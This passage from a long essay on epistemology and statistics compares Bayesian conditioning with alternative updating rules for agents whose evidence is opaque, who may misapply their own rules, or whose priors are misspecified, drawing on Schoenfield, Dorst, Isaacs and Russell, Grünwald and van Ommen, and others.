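| Condition on having learned it | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| Gallow's rule | 0.000 | 0.148 | 0.190 |

Ordinary conditioning improves as she becomes less reliable, because her mistakes sometimes move her away from a misleading credence, but it does worse than ignoring the dial at every level of reliability. Conditioning on having learned E beats ordinary conditioning if she is right about what she learned more than roughly 73% of the time, and beats ignoring the dial if she is right more than roughly 78% of the time.

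Schultheis proves a general version of the first comparison. She starts by distinguishing adopting a rule from following it. An agent adopts a rule by planning to follow it, but if she is wrong about what her evidence is, she will apply the rule to the wrong proposition. Schoenfield's theorem ranks rules by how well they do when followed, so it doesn't settle which rule a fallible agent should adopt.

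Schultheis therefore considers a slightly different rule, which is to condition on "I learned E, and I have identified my evidence correctly". For the dial, this gives the same credences as Schoenfield's rule. An agent who was sure of identifying her evidence correctly would expect this rule to be more accurate than ordinary conditioning whenever the two disagree. Under standard assumptions about how we score accuracy, a small change in her confidence can change the expected scores only slightly, so she must still expect the new rule to do better if she is nearly sure. Schultheis reports that in some models of the unmarked clock, any confidence above 50% is enough.

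So the fact that agents make mistakes about their evidence isn't enough to defend conditioning. But the theorem compares only two rules, so it doesn't show that Schultheis's rule is the best one to adopt. In the table, Gallow's rule does better at both 80% and 70%.

Schultheis objects to rules like Gallow's, which she describes as telling the agent to condition on the fact that she guessed her evidence was E. If the agent can be wrong about her evidence, she can also be wrong about what she guessed, and then she will misapply this rule too. That seems right if she follows the rule by first asking herself what she guessed. But the person in Gallow's room doesn't have to ask, because whichever button she hits sets her credences, even if she doesn't know which one it was. So the objection matters much less for an agent whose responses were set up beforehand.

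### Planning for what is true

Zendejas Medina defends ordinary conditioning, even when evidence is opaque, by asking which plans an agent has to carry out. An agent doesn't have to carry out the best plan for a situation just because she is in it. Suppose a poker player plans to raise if she has the best hand. She does, but she can't see the other players' cards, and the betting suggests that she is behind. She isn't irrational if she doesn't raise, because she never learned that the condition of her plan was met.

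He thinks Schoenfield's rule makes the corresponding mistake. The rule comes from the agent's best plan for "I learned E". When evidence is opaque, she can learn E without learning that she learned it, so she needn't carry out that plan. She has learned E, so she must carry out her best plan for E.

The argument for this has two steps. First, learning E rules out no possibility in which E is true, so it gives her no reason to revise her plans for what to do if E is true. Second, if her evidence implies that the condition of her preferred plan holds, she should act on that plan. For example, if someone prefers a raincoat to an umbrella when it rains, learning that it is raining gives her no reason to change her mind.

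Zendejas Medina shows that, under a few assumptions about how preferences between plans fit together, the agent should rank plans for E by their expected value given E. If accuracy is measured by a strictly proper score, the best plan is then to condition on E. He also gives a version of the argument that uses bets instead of accuracy. Suppose the agent's prior credence in some claim given E is 0.5, but her credence in it after learning E would be 0.6. Before learning E, she thinks that paying 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if the claim is true would be a bad plan for E. After learning exactly E, she is indifferent between buying the ticket and not buying it. Her preferences have changed, although she has learned nothing that could justify the change.

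For the dial, this gives the doctor a plan for "1 or 2", a plan for "2 or 3" and a plan for learning nothing. Each is the best plan for its condition, but together they lead to an expected loss of 2/3 on the bet because their conditions overlap. At position 2, the doctor carries out only the plan for learning nothing, although all three conditions are true.

Zendejas Medina says that he and Schoenfield answer different questions. Schoenfield asks how best to respond to the fact that one has learned E, while he asks how best to respond to the fact that E is true. He thinks his question is the right one for a theory of evidence, because whether E supports a claim depends on E, not on who has learned it. For example, the fact that it is raining is hardly evidence that I have evidence about the weather. This is a good reason to say that the doctor's evidence supports a credence of 1/2, but it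 doesn't give her a reason, before she looks, to prefer conditioning to ignoring the dial.

### Predictable changes of mind

In the hand example, the agent's expected future credence is higher than her present one, and she should still open her eyes. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst uses this possibility to argue that people can rationally predict which way their own opinions will move. One of his examples is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Harvard and Oxford. Most students at Oxford accepted a distinction between statements true by virtue of meaning and statements true because of how the world is, and most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no view, but he could predict his eventual view from his choice of university, even though that choice was not evidence for either view.

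Dorst thinks this can happen when evidence is ambiguous, so that a rational person is unsure how to respond to it. Imagine someone tosses a coin and shows Haley a string of letters with gaps. If the coin lands heads, some English word fits the string, as "planet" fits P_A_ET, and if it lands tails, no word does. Haley has seven seconds to look at the string.

If Haley finds a word, she knows what her credence should be. If she doesn't, there may still be something word-like about the string that ought to affect her credence, and she can't be sure whether there is. In Dorst's model, she finds a word with probability 1/4, misses one with probability 1/4, and has no word to find with probability 1/2. Her rational credence in heads is 1 in the first case, 2/3 in the second and 1/3 in the third. Her expected credence rises from 0.5 to 0.583, and her expected squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.083.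 If she conditioned only on whether she had found a word, her expected credence would stay at 0.5, but her expected squared error would fall only to 0.167.

So Haley expects each search to make her more accurate. But suppose she does 100 searches with separate coins. She will typically end up expecting about 58 of the strings to have words. If she treats the strings as independent, she will be about 97% sure that more than half do. Before starting, she was 46% confident of that claim and could foresee becoming too confident of it. Dorst suggests that political opinions can drift in this way, through a series of steps that are each expected to improve accuracy.

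A forum essay, *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, replies that the ambiguity disappears once we write down Haley's whole prior. In the model, a string is word-like exactly when a word fits it. If Haley really responds to word-likeness, she is responding to the presence of a word and could be certain that there is one. If she has only an unreliable hunch, her prior should include the chance of having that hunch with and without a word, and she should condition on it. Suppose that after a failed search she has a hunch that there is a word, with probability 2/3 if there is one and 1/3 if there isn't. Her credence in heads should then be 1/2 with the hunch and 1/5 without it. Her average credence, including the searches that succeed, is exactly 1/2.

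The calculation is correct if Haley can tell whether she had the hunch. Dorst denies that a rational person can always tell such things, and the essay treats his denial as a confusion about what Haley observes. This disagreement, like the one over the dial, is about transparency.

A commenter on the essay tries to settle the matter with two bets. A buyer purchases a ticket from Haley that pays 1 if the coin lands heads, and arranges to buy, after her search, another that pays 1 if it lands tails. If Haley expects to become more confident of heads, she should expect to sell the second ticket cheaply. The two tickets together are certain to pay 1, but at the credences in Dorst's model she would receive 0.50 for the first and 0, 1/3 or 2/3 for the second, an average of 0.917 for the pair.

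This isn't quite a Dutch book, because she receives 1.167 and comes out ahead when no word fits the string. To profit on average, the buyer must also offer her exactly the price that matches her credence each time, and so must know her credence even when she may not. If she thought about the price, she could infer from it whether there was a word. At any price that doesn't depend on what she finds, she does at least as well by searching first. Haley therefore has good reason to search. But if she could choose how each of her responses changed her credences, as the person in Gallow's room can, she would change 2/3 to 1 and 1/3 to 0.

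### One rule for many situations

So far we have judged each rule in a situation that the agent knows she will face. Meehan and Zhang (2025), in *Bayes Is Back*, propose judging rules by their total expected accuracy across all learning situations, including those where evidence isn't transparent. They consider rules that are "globally evidentially constant", which roughly means that a rule prescribes the same response to the same evidence in every situation. They show that conditioning has the highest total among these rules.

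Schoenfield's rule isn't constant in this way. If the doctor learns "1 or 2" from the dial across the ward, the rule assigns credence 0 to "2", because at position 2 she would have learned nothing. If she learns "1 or 2" from a colleague who says it whenever it is true, the rule assigns "2" a credence of 1/2.

Counting the possible dials shows why requiring constancy favours conditioning. Suppose the doctor only ever learns truths. At each of the three positions, she might learn one of four things about the pointer. At position 1, for example, they are "1", "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and nothing. So there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible dials. She learns "1 or 2" at position 1 on 16 of them and at position 2 on 16. If she must respond to "1 or 2" in the same way on every dial, her best credence in "2" is therefore 1/2. The same reasoning works for everything else she might learn. Averaged over the 64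 dials, her expected squared error for "2" is 0.139 if she conditions and 0.222 if she ignores the dial.

This explains why conditioning is a good general habit. But a doctor who knows she is looking at the dial across the ward has no obvious reason to care how her rule would do on the other 63. She still does better, by her own prior, to ignore this one.

If the doctor doesn't know which dial she has, her prior should reflect that uncertainty. Suppose she thinks all 64 dials are equally likely, wherever the pointer is. Then "I learned '1 or 2'" is as probable at position 1 as at position 2, and conditioning on it gives "2" a credence of 1/2. Schoenfield's rule here agrees with ordinary conditioning. The doctor has reason to depart from ordinary conditioning only to the extent that she knows how the pointer's position affects what she learns.

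## What if the agent doubts that it will carry out its rule?

The doctor looking at the dial couldn't tell what she had learned. An agent can also have clear evidence and fail to respond to it as planned. The proofs for conditioning assume this never happens.

Suppose that before her shift the doctor works out the right credence for each test result, 0.632 for a positive and 0.097 for a negative. Late in a long shift she sometimes mixes up the results and, without noticing, adopts the credence meant for the other one. Let q be the probability of a mix-up, which is the same for both results and for sick and healthy patients.

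Schultheis's distinction between following a rule and adopting it applies here too. We can rate a rule by how well the doctor would do if she followed it, or by how well she would do if she adopted it, that is, set out to follow it but sometimes failed.

In the original treatment decision, where treating a patient gained or lost 10 units, following the conditioning rule was worth 1 unit per patient. If the doctor only adopts it, the proportion of patients who are sick and whom she treats falls from 0.24 to 0.24 − 0.18q. The proportion who are healthy and whom she treats rises from 0.14 to 0.14 + 0.42q. Adopting the rule is therefore worth

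10 × (0.10 − 0.60q) = 1 − 6q

When q is above 1/6, she does better to ignore the test. If q is 0.3, trying to condition loses 0.8 units per patient and gives her an expected squared error of 0.228, compared with 0.210 if she ignores the test. If she tries to follow the half-step rule and makes the same mix-ups, her expected squared error is 0.201. So although the half-step rule has no advantage over conditioning for a doctor who never makes mix-ups, here it is the most accurate of the three.

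### Allowing for the mix-ups

A Bayesian can reply that the doctor should include her mix-ups in her prior. At q = 0.3, she expects the result to seem positive for 45.2 patients in every 100, of whom 18.6 are sick. So her credence that a patient is sick should be 18.6/45.2, or about 0.41, when the result seems positive, and 0.21 when it seems negative. She then treats nobody, which is the right decision for her, and her expected squared error falls to 0.200. She is in the same position as a doctor who never mixes up results but has a worse test that comes up positive in 62% of sick people and 38% of healthy ones.

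Whether this counts as conditioning depends on what she has learned. If she has learned only that the result seems positive, conditioning gives 0.41. If she has learned that the result *is* positive but may then misuse that information, conditioning on "the result is positive and it seems positive to me" gives 0.632 again, because her mix-ups have nothing to do with the disease. To reach 0.41 in this case, she must ignore the result itself and use only how it seems to her. That is a non-Bayesian update, and she has reason to plan it because she can't rely on herself to use the result properly.

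If she couldn't trust the first step, it's unclear why she should trust this second one. Suppose she also swaps 0.41 and 0.21 by mistake 30% of the time. She then ends up with the wrong one of the pair whenever exactly one of the two swaps occurs, which is 42% of the time. If she allows for this too, her credences become 0.34 and 0.26. Each further layer of doubt brings both numbers closer to her prior of 0.3, until she is ignoring the test.

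This regress does not affect the treatment decision. All of these credences are below 0.5, so she treats nobody whichever one she adopts. The instruction is the same for both results, so she can't mix it up. She can also do the second calculation before her shift, when she is rested, and ask a colleague to check it. If the correction would be as error-prone as the original update, she has to count its errors too.

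### A pilot short of oxygen

Philosophers discuss such doubts under the heading of higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether one's own beliefs are rational. Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, uses the example of Aisha, a pilot who wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her instruments and maps support one answer to degree 0.99, but she needs a complex calculation to find out which. She correctly concludes that she has enough. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning. She knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

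"Steadfasters" think that Aisha's credence should stay at 0.99, because the state of her brain doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank. "Calibrationists" think it should fall to 0.5. If we rate the policies by how well she would do by following them, the steadfast one does much better, with an expected squared error of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. Schoenfield shows that this is why the standard accuracy argument for conditioning favours steadfastness.

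The ranking reverses if we ask which policy Aisha should adopt. If she sets out to be steadfast, she should expect to give 0.99 to the truth half the time and to the falsehood half the time, for an expected penalty of

0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.99² = 0.49

A plan to adopt a credence of 0.5 still has a penalty of 0.25, while a plan to adopt a compromise credence of 0.7 in her own conclusion has a penalty of 0.29. If pilots at her altitude were right 80% of the time, the best plan would be to adopt a credence of 0.8 in whatever she concluded. Schoenfield proves that, under every strictly proper score, an agent does best to plan to adopt a credence in her own judgement equal to its expected reliability.

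Even if Aisha is thinking clearly, the plan is still the best one for her to make in advance, since she can't tell whether the altitude has affected her. Schoenfield assumes that hypoxia wouldn't stop her from carrying it out. This is reasonable for a credence of 0.5, which takes no calculation.

Schoenfield doesn't think we can dismiss a rule just because we expect to break it, as in the case of the mother who expects to overrate her child. The objection to a demanding rule is that adopting some other rule would predictably turn out better. Schoenfield compares adopting the demanding rule to planning a holiday on the moon. A moon holiday would be more exciting than camping, but someone who plans one will probably spend the holiday at home.

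### Do the two standards really disagree?

Robert Steel makes a similar argument in *Anticipating Failure and Avoiding It* (2018). According to Topey's *Best Laid Plans*, Steel holds that an agent shouldn't try to condition if it has excellent evidence that it will fail and that the results will be bad. The doctor has such evidence when q is 0.3.

Topey argues that Schoenfield and Steel have misidentified their disagreement with Greaves and Wallace, because the best rule to follow and the best rule to adopt are always the same. Greaves and Wallace compare only rules available to the agent. Topey counts a rule as available if the agent can be sure that she would follow it after adopting it. For such a rule, the rating for following it and the rating for adopting it are equal by definition.

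That leaves the rules an agent would adopt and then break. Topey points out that we can describe whatever she expects to do instead as a rule of its own, using probabilities if necessary. When the doctor tries to condition, for example, she is in effect following this rule:

- After a positive result, adopt 0.632 with probability 0.7 and 0.097 with probability 0.3.
- After a negative result, adopt 0.097 with probability 0.7 and 0.632 with probability 0.3.

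She can follow this rule without fail by trying to condition, so it was already one of the available rules. Adopting an unavailable rule can therefore never give her anything better than the best available one.

Topey thinks the dispute is really over how far to idealise the agent. Greaves and Wallace consider an agent who has no cognitive limits and is certain of this, so it can always condition. Conditioning isn't available to a doctor who mixes up 30% of her results. Topey doubts that we should idealise that far, since even a perfect reasoner might get misleading evidence that it reasons badly.

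Topey finds it plausible, but doesn't prove, that an agent can commit herself to whatever she would end up doing if she tried and failed. This might not be true of someone who can try sincerely only while she believes she will succeed. If the doctor gave up trying once she knew her error rate, she couldn't deliberately follow the rule above. Otherwise Topey seems to be right, and we can settle which rule the doctor should prefer by asking what she can do, without first choosing between the two standards.

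### The best plan for an unreliable agent

Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, work out which plan is most accurate for agents with a certain kind of unreliability. A plan assigns a set of credences to each possible state of the world. The agent in effect guesses which state she is in, then adopts the credences her plan assigns to that state. She has a prior over every combination of true state and guess. The best plan assigns to state t the credences

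P(state | my guess is t)

This is how the doctor got 0.41. Isaacs and Russell add that the agent needn't literally guess anything, or have any opinion about what she has guessed. The guess can just be a way to calculate how her responses vary with the facts.

In one of their cases, you are waiting in a café for an old friend. The next person through the door is equally likely to be your friend or a stranger who looks similar. You always recognise your friend, but there is a 50% chance that you will respond to the stranger as if they were your friend. Some philosophers would say that seeing your friend gives you evidence that settles the matter, while seeing the stranger gives you no relevant evidence. That suggests planning to be certain if it's your friend and to keep your credence at 0.5 if it isn't.

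This plan has an expected squared error of 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 from staying at 0.5 throughout, because in a quarter of all arrivals you will be certain that a stranger is your friend. The best plan is to have a credence of 2/3 that it is your friend when your friend arrives and 0 when a stranger does, which has an expected error of 0.167. You respond as if it were your friend in three quarters of cases, and it really is your friend in two thirds of those, while you respond the other way only to strangers. The change from 1/2 to 2/3 doesn't come from conditioning on any set of states, since you haven't ruled any out.

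Another case is a clock like Williamson's, with twelve positions. Your guess about the pointer's position is equally likely to be correct, one position too low or one too high, wherever the pointer is. Schoenfield's earlier theorem favours a rule that makes you certain of the pointer's true position. But if you adopt that rule, you will be certain of the wrong position two thirds of the time. Your expected penalty, the sum of squared errors over the twelve positions, is then 1.33, compared with 0.92 if you ignore the clock. The best plan is to spread your credence equally over your guess and the positions on either side, for a penalty of 0.67. This is the plan to condition on the pointer being within one step of its true position.

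In *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, Schwarz is surprised that ordinary conditioning comes out best for the clock, since the general formula looks more like Gallow's rule. Conditioning comes out best here because the three guesses are equally likely. If you guessed correctly more often than not, as in Gallow's example with the buttons, the formula would favour your guess, while conditioning on the three positions would still give each a probability of 1/3.

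Isaacs and Russell also prove that conditioning on a given partition is the best plan for such an agent exactly when she never guesses a state in the wrong cell and her guess carries no information about which state within the cell is the true one. The doctor's mix-ups violate the first condition. If she never mixed up the results but had a reliable hunch about which patients were sick, she would violate the second, because the hunch would give her information beyond the test result.

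These results assume that the agent always adopts credences that her plan assigns to some state, and that her pattern of mistakes is the same whatever she plans. Isaacs and Russell describe someone for whom the first assumption fails. Her brother has entered a music competition, and if he wins, he has a 90% chance of getting into the school he wants. But she is so invested in his success that, whatever she aims for, she can sustain only credences of 0, 0.5 and 1. If he wins, her expected squared error is 0.1 if she becomes certain that he will get in and 0.25 if she stays at 0.5, so she should be certain by that measure. But the logarithmic score penalises certainty in a falsehood infinitely, so by that score she should stay at 0.5. The best plan for an unreliable agent can therefore depend on which strictly proper score we use to measure accuracy.

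Schwarz doubts that guesses are a good model of updating. Conditioning doesn't seem to involve guessing which world is actual, and he sees no reason why every plan open to an agent should rely on the same guess. He also separates the best credence an agent can manage from the one she ideally ought to have. The sister ought ideally to have a credence of 0.9, and the three credences she can sustain are all wrong. An agent with an imperfect thermometer, however, isn't irrational. On this view, the doctor who sees a clear positive and plans for 0.41 is choosing the best credence she can manage given a fault of her own, while a doctor with a worse test would have no fault to correct.

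### Is conditioning a plan at all?

Horowitz (2025) argues in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring* that conditioning is neither a good plan to follow nor a good plan to make, although it is a good disposition to have. She starts from the idea that a plan is good if we expect it to lead to accurate beliefs when we carry it out, so we should judge it only in situations where we do carry it out. In those situations we have learned the evidence, so we already have to condition on "I learned E" rather than on E. We have also adopted the belief that the plan prescribes, which can matter too.

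Suppose Horowitz is buying her son a salamander, either red or spotted, and likes you to be right. She will buy whichever one you believe she will buy, and if you are undecided, she will toss a coin. Planning to have a credence of 0.5 in "red" has a squared error of 0.25, while planning to be certain of "red" has none, because your certainty makes it true. Yet you have no evidence that favours red, and Horowitz thinks such certainty looks irrational. She credits Jennifer Carr with an earlier discussion of this problem.

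Horowitz adds that if we judge a response only in situations where it is the rational one, we will have to ignore any evidence that it isn't. Aisha, for example, would have to ignore the altitude.

The salamander example shows that the value of adopting a rule includes everything that adopting it causes, whereas the proofs for conditioning hold most of those effects fixed. The example doesn't change the doctor's calculations, because her credence doesn't affect whether a patient was already sick.

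### Turning down free information

So far the doctor has been able to plan around her mistakes. If she can't, she may prefer not to see the test result at all. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, points out that Good's theorem about free evidence requires the agent to be certain that she will condition, and that it isn't enough that she in fact will.

In Neth's first example, Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin. She can bet on heads or tails, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can decline. Without further information, she declines. Before choosing, she may see the first toss for free. If she conditions on the result, she will still decline, because the tosses are independent. But she thinks there is a probability ε that she will instead commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90% confident that the second toss will differ from the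 first. She would then bet, with a true expected value of −$0.50. So seeing the first toss is worth −ε/2 dollars to her, and she should refuse to look.

That information could never have helped Ann, but she can also have reason to refuse information that is useful. Suppose the coin has an unknown bias, and after seeing heads she should have a credence of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads too. She may bet on either side at even stakes of $1, or take a larger bet that wins $2 or loses $10. If she conditions, she takes the small bet on the side she saw, for an expected gain of 1/3. If she overreacts to the first toss, she takes the large bet, for an expected loss of 2. (Neth has her become 90% confident, at which point the two bets look equally good to her. With any higher credence she would prefer the large one.) Looking is therefore worth

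(1 − ε) × 1/3 − 2ε

This is negative if ε is above 1/7, and she should then choose without looking.

Ann may never make either mistake, but Neth argues that she has good reason not to rule them out. Whether she will condition is an empirical question, and a stroke could prevent it. Psychologists have found that people often reason in ways other than conditioning. And if she gave failure a probability of zero, no later evidence could change her mind as long as she conditioned, not even the news that she had taken a drug that causes the gambler's fallacy. Neth lists Carr among several philosophers who defend similar ideas about rational self-doubt.

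Neth thinks this can explain why some people refuse medical tests. A patient may fear that she or her doctors will see a worrying trend in random fluctuations, and that she will end up with treatment she doesn't need.

But correcting the mistake is better than refusing to look. If Ann could bar herself from the large bets in advance, seeing the first toss would be worth 1/3 to her whatever the value of ε. The doctor has no reason to refuse a free test if she can trust herself to use 0.41 and 0.21. So Neth's result applies to agents who can foresee their errors but can't make their later selves allow for them.

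### What the doctor has to know about her errors

The doctor's suspicion that she might fail to carry out her rule is not enough reason to prefer another one. At q = 0.1, trying to condition is still worth 0.4 units per patient, so she should keep treating patients whose results seem positive.

For a single patient, only her average estimate of q matters, because the value of trying to condition falls in a straight line as q rises. If she thinks q is equally likely to be 0 or 0.3, the average is 0.15, and trying to condition is worth 0.1. If she thinks q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the average is 0.2, and trying to condition is worth −0.2.

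But she needs to know which kind of error she makes. If she mistakes 30% of negatives for positives and never makes the opposite mistake, trying to condition is worth −0.5 units per patient. If she instead mistakes 30% of positives for negatives, it is worth 0.7, because she treats fewer patients but those she treats are still more likely than not to be sick. In that case she has no reason to treat differently when a result seems positive.

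She also needs to know whether her error rate depends on which rule she tries to follow. If she became careless after deciding that the test hardly mattered, an error rate measured while she was trying to condition would no longer apply.

Finally, she needs evidence about her errors that doesn't come from the same faulty reasoning. She could ask a colleague to compare her past readings with the strips. If her true error rate is 5% but she believes it is 30%, she will treat nobody and forgo 0.7 units per patient. That is still the better choice by her own prior, though an outsider who knew her record would object. If her rate really is 30%, a checklist that prevents mix-ups would be worth up to 1 unit per patient to her, because she could go back to conditioning on the result.

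## What if the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses?

A doctor who knows how often she mixes up results can allow for those mistakes, but her prior could also be wrong in a way that has never occurred to her. A prior is misspecified if it gives probability zero to the process that produces the data. An agent with such a prior can calculate perfectly, know exactly what it has learned and follow its updating rule every time, and still predict badly for ever.

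### A fair coin that the agent has ruled out

*Radical Probabilism* illustrates the problem with a coin. The coin is fair, but an agent is certain that its chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, and gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.5.

Heads is twice as likely on one hypothesis as on the other, so each head doubles the odds that the chance is 2/3 and each tail halves them. After any number of flips, those odds are

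2^(heads − tails) to 1

Since the coin is fair, the number of heads minus the number of tails is a random walk that goes up or down by one with equal probability on each flip. After n flips it is typically about √n from zero, and with probability 1 it keeps returning to zero. A lead of ten heads gives odds of 1,024 to 1. After 10,000 flips, there is a 93% chance that the agent is more than 99.9% sure of one of its two false hypotheses. Eventually its credence in that hypothesis will fall back to 0.5, and it may then become just as sure of the other.

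We can measure the damage by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. An agent that is nearly sure of either hypothesis predicts heads with probability of about 1/3 or 2/3. On a fair coin, both predictions have an average log loss of about 0.752 per flip. If the agent had kept its credence in each hypothesis at 0.5, it would have predicted heads with probability 1/2, the average of 1/3 and 2/3, and its log loss would have been about 0.693 per flip.

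A bookmaker can profit from these swings, much as a trader in logical induction could profit from prices that never settle. He buys a bet on the 2/3 hypothesis from the agent at a price of 1/3 and sells it back at 2/3, making 1/3 each time. On average, he can do this about 20 times in the first 10,000 flips. Demski thinks a rational agent should notice the pattern and stop moving its credences so far, since they will swing back. Conditioning doesn't allow this, because every head doubles the odds of the 2/3 hypothesis, however many flips came before.

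### When one hypothesis is closest

The agent's credences never settle because its two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. In 1966 Robert Berk proved that, under certain technical conditions, an agent with a misspecified prior eventually concentrates its credence on whichever hypotheses are closest to the truth. Distance from the truth here is Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra log loss from predicting with the hypothesis instead of the true chances.

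If the coin's true chance of heads is 0.6, the average log loss is 0.683 for the hypothesis of 2/3 and 0.821 for 1/3. After 100 flips, heads typically outnumber tails by about 20, which puts the odds for 2/3 at around a million to one. The agent ends up certain of a false hypothesis, but its predictions are nearly as good as those of someone who knows the true chance, whose average log loss is 0.673.

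Misspecification can still slow the agent's learning. After 50 flips of this coin, there is about a 10% chance that the evidence doesn't yet favour 2/3. If the chance of heads really were 2/3, that figure would be about 1%. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, make the same point with hypotheses of 0.2 and 0.8. They add that if the set of hypotheses is large enough, some bad one may always happen to be ahead.

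Conditioning guarantees that, however the coin lands, the agent's total log loss over any number of flips is at most ln 2, or about 0.693, more than that of the better of its two hypotheses. This is because the probability the agent gives to a whole sequence of flips is the average of the probabilities under the two hypotheses, which is at least half the larger one. With the fair coin, the guarantee helps little because the better hypothesis also predicts badly.

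### Giving the evidence less weight

Tempered updating is a more cautious rule. It raises the likelihood, the probability of the evidence on each hypothesis, to a power η below 1 before combining it with the prior:

new credence in a hypothesis ∝ prior × (likelihood)^η

With η = 1 this is conditioning, and with η = 0 the agent never learns anything. In the disease test, using a power of 1/2 reduces the likelihood ratio from four to two, so the doctor's credence rises from 0.3 to 0.462 after a positive result and falls to 0.176 after a negative one. These credences are close to those the half-step rule gives, and they are exactly what she would get by conditioning if she thought the test came up positive in 2/3 of sick people and 1/3 of healthy ones.

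For the coin, tempering changes the odds to 2^(η × (heads − tails)). The table shows the odds in favour of the leading hypothesis when its lead is √n.

| Flips of a fair coin | Power 1 | Power 0.1 | Power 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,024 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.07 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 10^30 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^301 to 1 | 10^30 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |

So a fixed power only postpones the swings. It also slows learning if the agent was right about the coin. With a true chance of 2/3, conditioning typically reaches odds of 1,024 to 1 after 30 flips, while a power of 0.1 takes 300 flips and a power of 0.01 takes 3,000.

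A power that shrinks as the data accumulate can do better. With a power of n^(−0.75), which is 0.001 after 10,000 flips, the odds stay near even for a fair coin. For a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads, they rise to about 4 to 1 after 10,000 flips and 80 to 1 after a million. This agent eventually behaves sensibly in both cases, but it learns about the biased coin extremely slowly when it could have learned quickly.

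### Regression with too many easy points

Grünwald and van Ommen tested tempering on linear regression, which models a quantity as a weighted sum of other quantities, called predictors, plus random noise. In their main experiments, 50 or 100 predictors were available, but only four mattered, each with a weight of 0.1. The Bayesian had to learn which predictors to use, their weights and the size of the noise. Under all its hypotheses, the noise was equally large everywhere.

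In one version of the experiment this was true. In the other, they tossed a fair coin for each data point. On tails, they generated the point as before but with twice the noise variance. On heads, they set every predictor and the outcome to zero. These "easy" points lie on the correct regression line, which was among the hypotheses, so one might expect them to be harmless.

Conditioning did very well in the first version and badly in the second. Up to about 100 data points, its squared prediction error was around three times that of the best hypothesis. It used far too many predictors and was overconfident about its accuracy. It recovered in very large samples, but this took more data with 100 predictors than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with infinitely many predictors it would never recover, though their experiments can't prove this.

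Complicated hypotheses with different weights make nearly the same prediction when all the predictors are zero, but they disagree elsewhere. A blend of them is therefore less uncertain at those points than at others, which matches the real noise better than any single hypothesis can. Conditioning keeps the blend because its log loss is low, even though its average prediction is poor by squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen say that standard Bayes is fine for someone who cares only about log loss.

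SafeBayes, their method for choosing the power, removes the advantage of blending. For each candidate power, it goes through the data in order and computes the tempered credences before each new point. It then calculates the expected log loss of predicting that point with a single hypothesis drawn at random according to those credences. It picks the power with the lowest total loss. In an example with 100 data points, the chosen power was about 0.4.

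SafeBayes needed about twice as many data points in the second version as in the first to reach the same accuracy, which is reasonable when half the points contain little information. In the first version, it did slightly worse than conditioning. Choosing the power by ordinary log loss failed because the blend scores well on log loss.

With the fair coin, the ranking of these two methods reverses. Ordinary log loss favours a low power, because an even blend of 1/3 and 2/3 gives the true probability of 1/2. SafeBayes's choice of power depends only on luck, because a hypothesis drawn at random has an expected log loss of 0.752 whatever the power. So an agent can't choose a power well without knowing whether it wants good blended predictions or a good single hypothesis.

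Grünwald and van Ommen call their test "evilly chosen" and say its relevance to real data needs further study. When they added a little noise to the easy points, the problem persisted on a smaller scale.

### Updating without a model of the data

Misspecification is a smaller worry for an agent that doesn't need a full model of its data. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replace the likelihood with any loss function that connects the data to the quantity of interest:

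new weight on an answer ∝ prior weight × e^(−w × total loss)

Bayes' rule is the special case where the loss is log loss and w is 1. *A Robust Bayesian Exponentially Tilted Empirical Likelihood Method* (2018) summarises their argument for the general rule, which is that a coherent agent should prefer the new weights with the lowest expected loss, counting both the misfit with the data and the distance from the prior.

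Suppose a clinic manager wants to know the median waiting time. She can use absolute error as the loss, since the median minimises it, without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Three patients wait 8, 12 and 25 minutes. The total error is 19 minutes for a guess of 10 and 25 minutes for a guess of 20. With equal prior weights and w = 0.1, the odds for 10 over 20 become e^0.6 to 1, which gives 10 a weight of 0.65. With w = 1, its weight is 0.998. If she recorded the times in seconds and kept w = 0.1, she would be practically certain of 10 minutes after three patients.

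The probability model fixes this scale for an ordinary likelihood, but here the manager has to set it herself. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that she must calibrate w against the prior for the results to keep their meaning as probabilities.

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, go further and question whether such weights are beliefs. They prove that the update matches conditioning only if the loss is the log loss of some probability model, up to a scale factor and a term that depends only on the data. For other losses, they interpret the weights as a rule for choosing an answer at random. An agent that only minimised expected loss would put all its weight on the best answer, so an agent needs a further preference to use such a rule, such as a dislike of moving far from its starting weights.

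The tempered doctor meets this condition, since her update matches conditioning on the result of a less accurate test. With more hypotheses, a match is often impossible. Suppose an agent considers three possible chances of heads for a coin, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and tempers by raising the likelihoods to the power of 1/2. No three chances would let an agent who conditions from the same prior reach the same credences as the tempering agent whichever way the coin lands.

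This weakens some of the claims made for loss-based rules. The manager may have good reason to use her 0.65 when choosing a figure to plan around, but that doesn't mean she should accept bets at that price on the median being 10.

### When tempering helps prediction

Tempering often makes little difference once there is plenty of data. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that its effect on predictions vanishes in large samples if the agent's credences concentrate around a single hypothesis.

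To see why, take an agent that allows every chance of heads from 0 to 1 and starts with equal credence in each. The table gives its probability that the next flip will be heads.

| Data | Power 1 | Power 0.5 | Power 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
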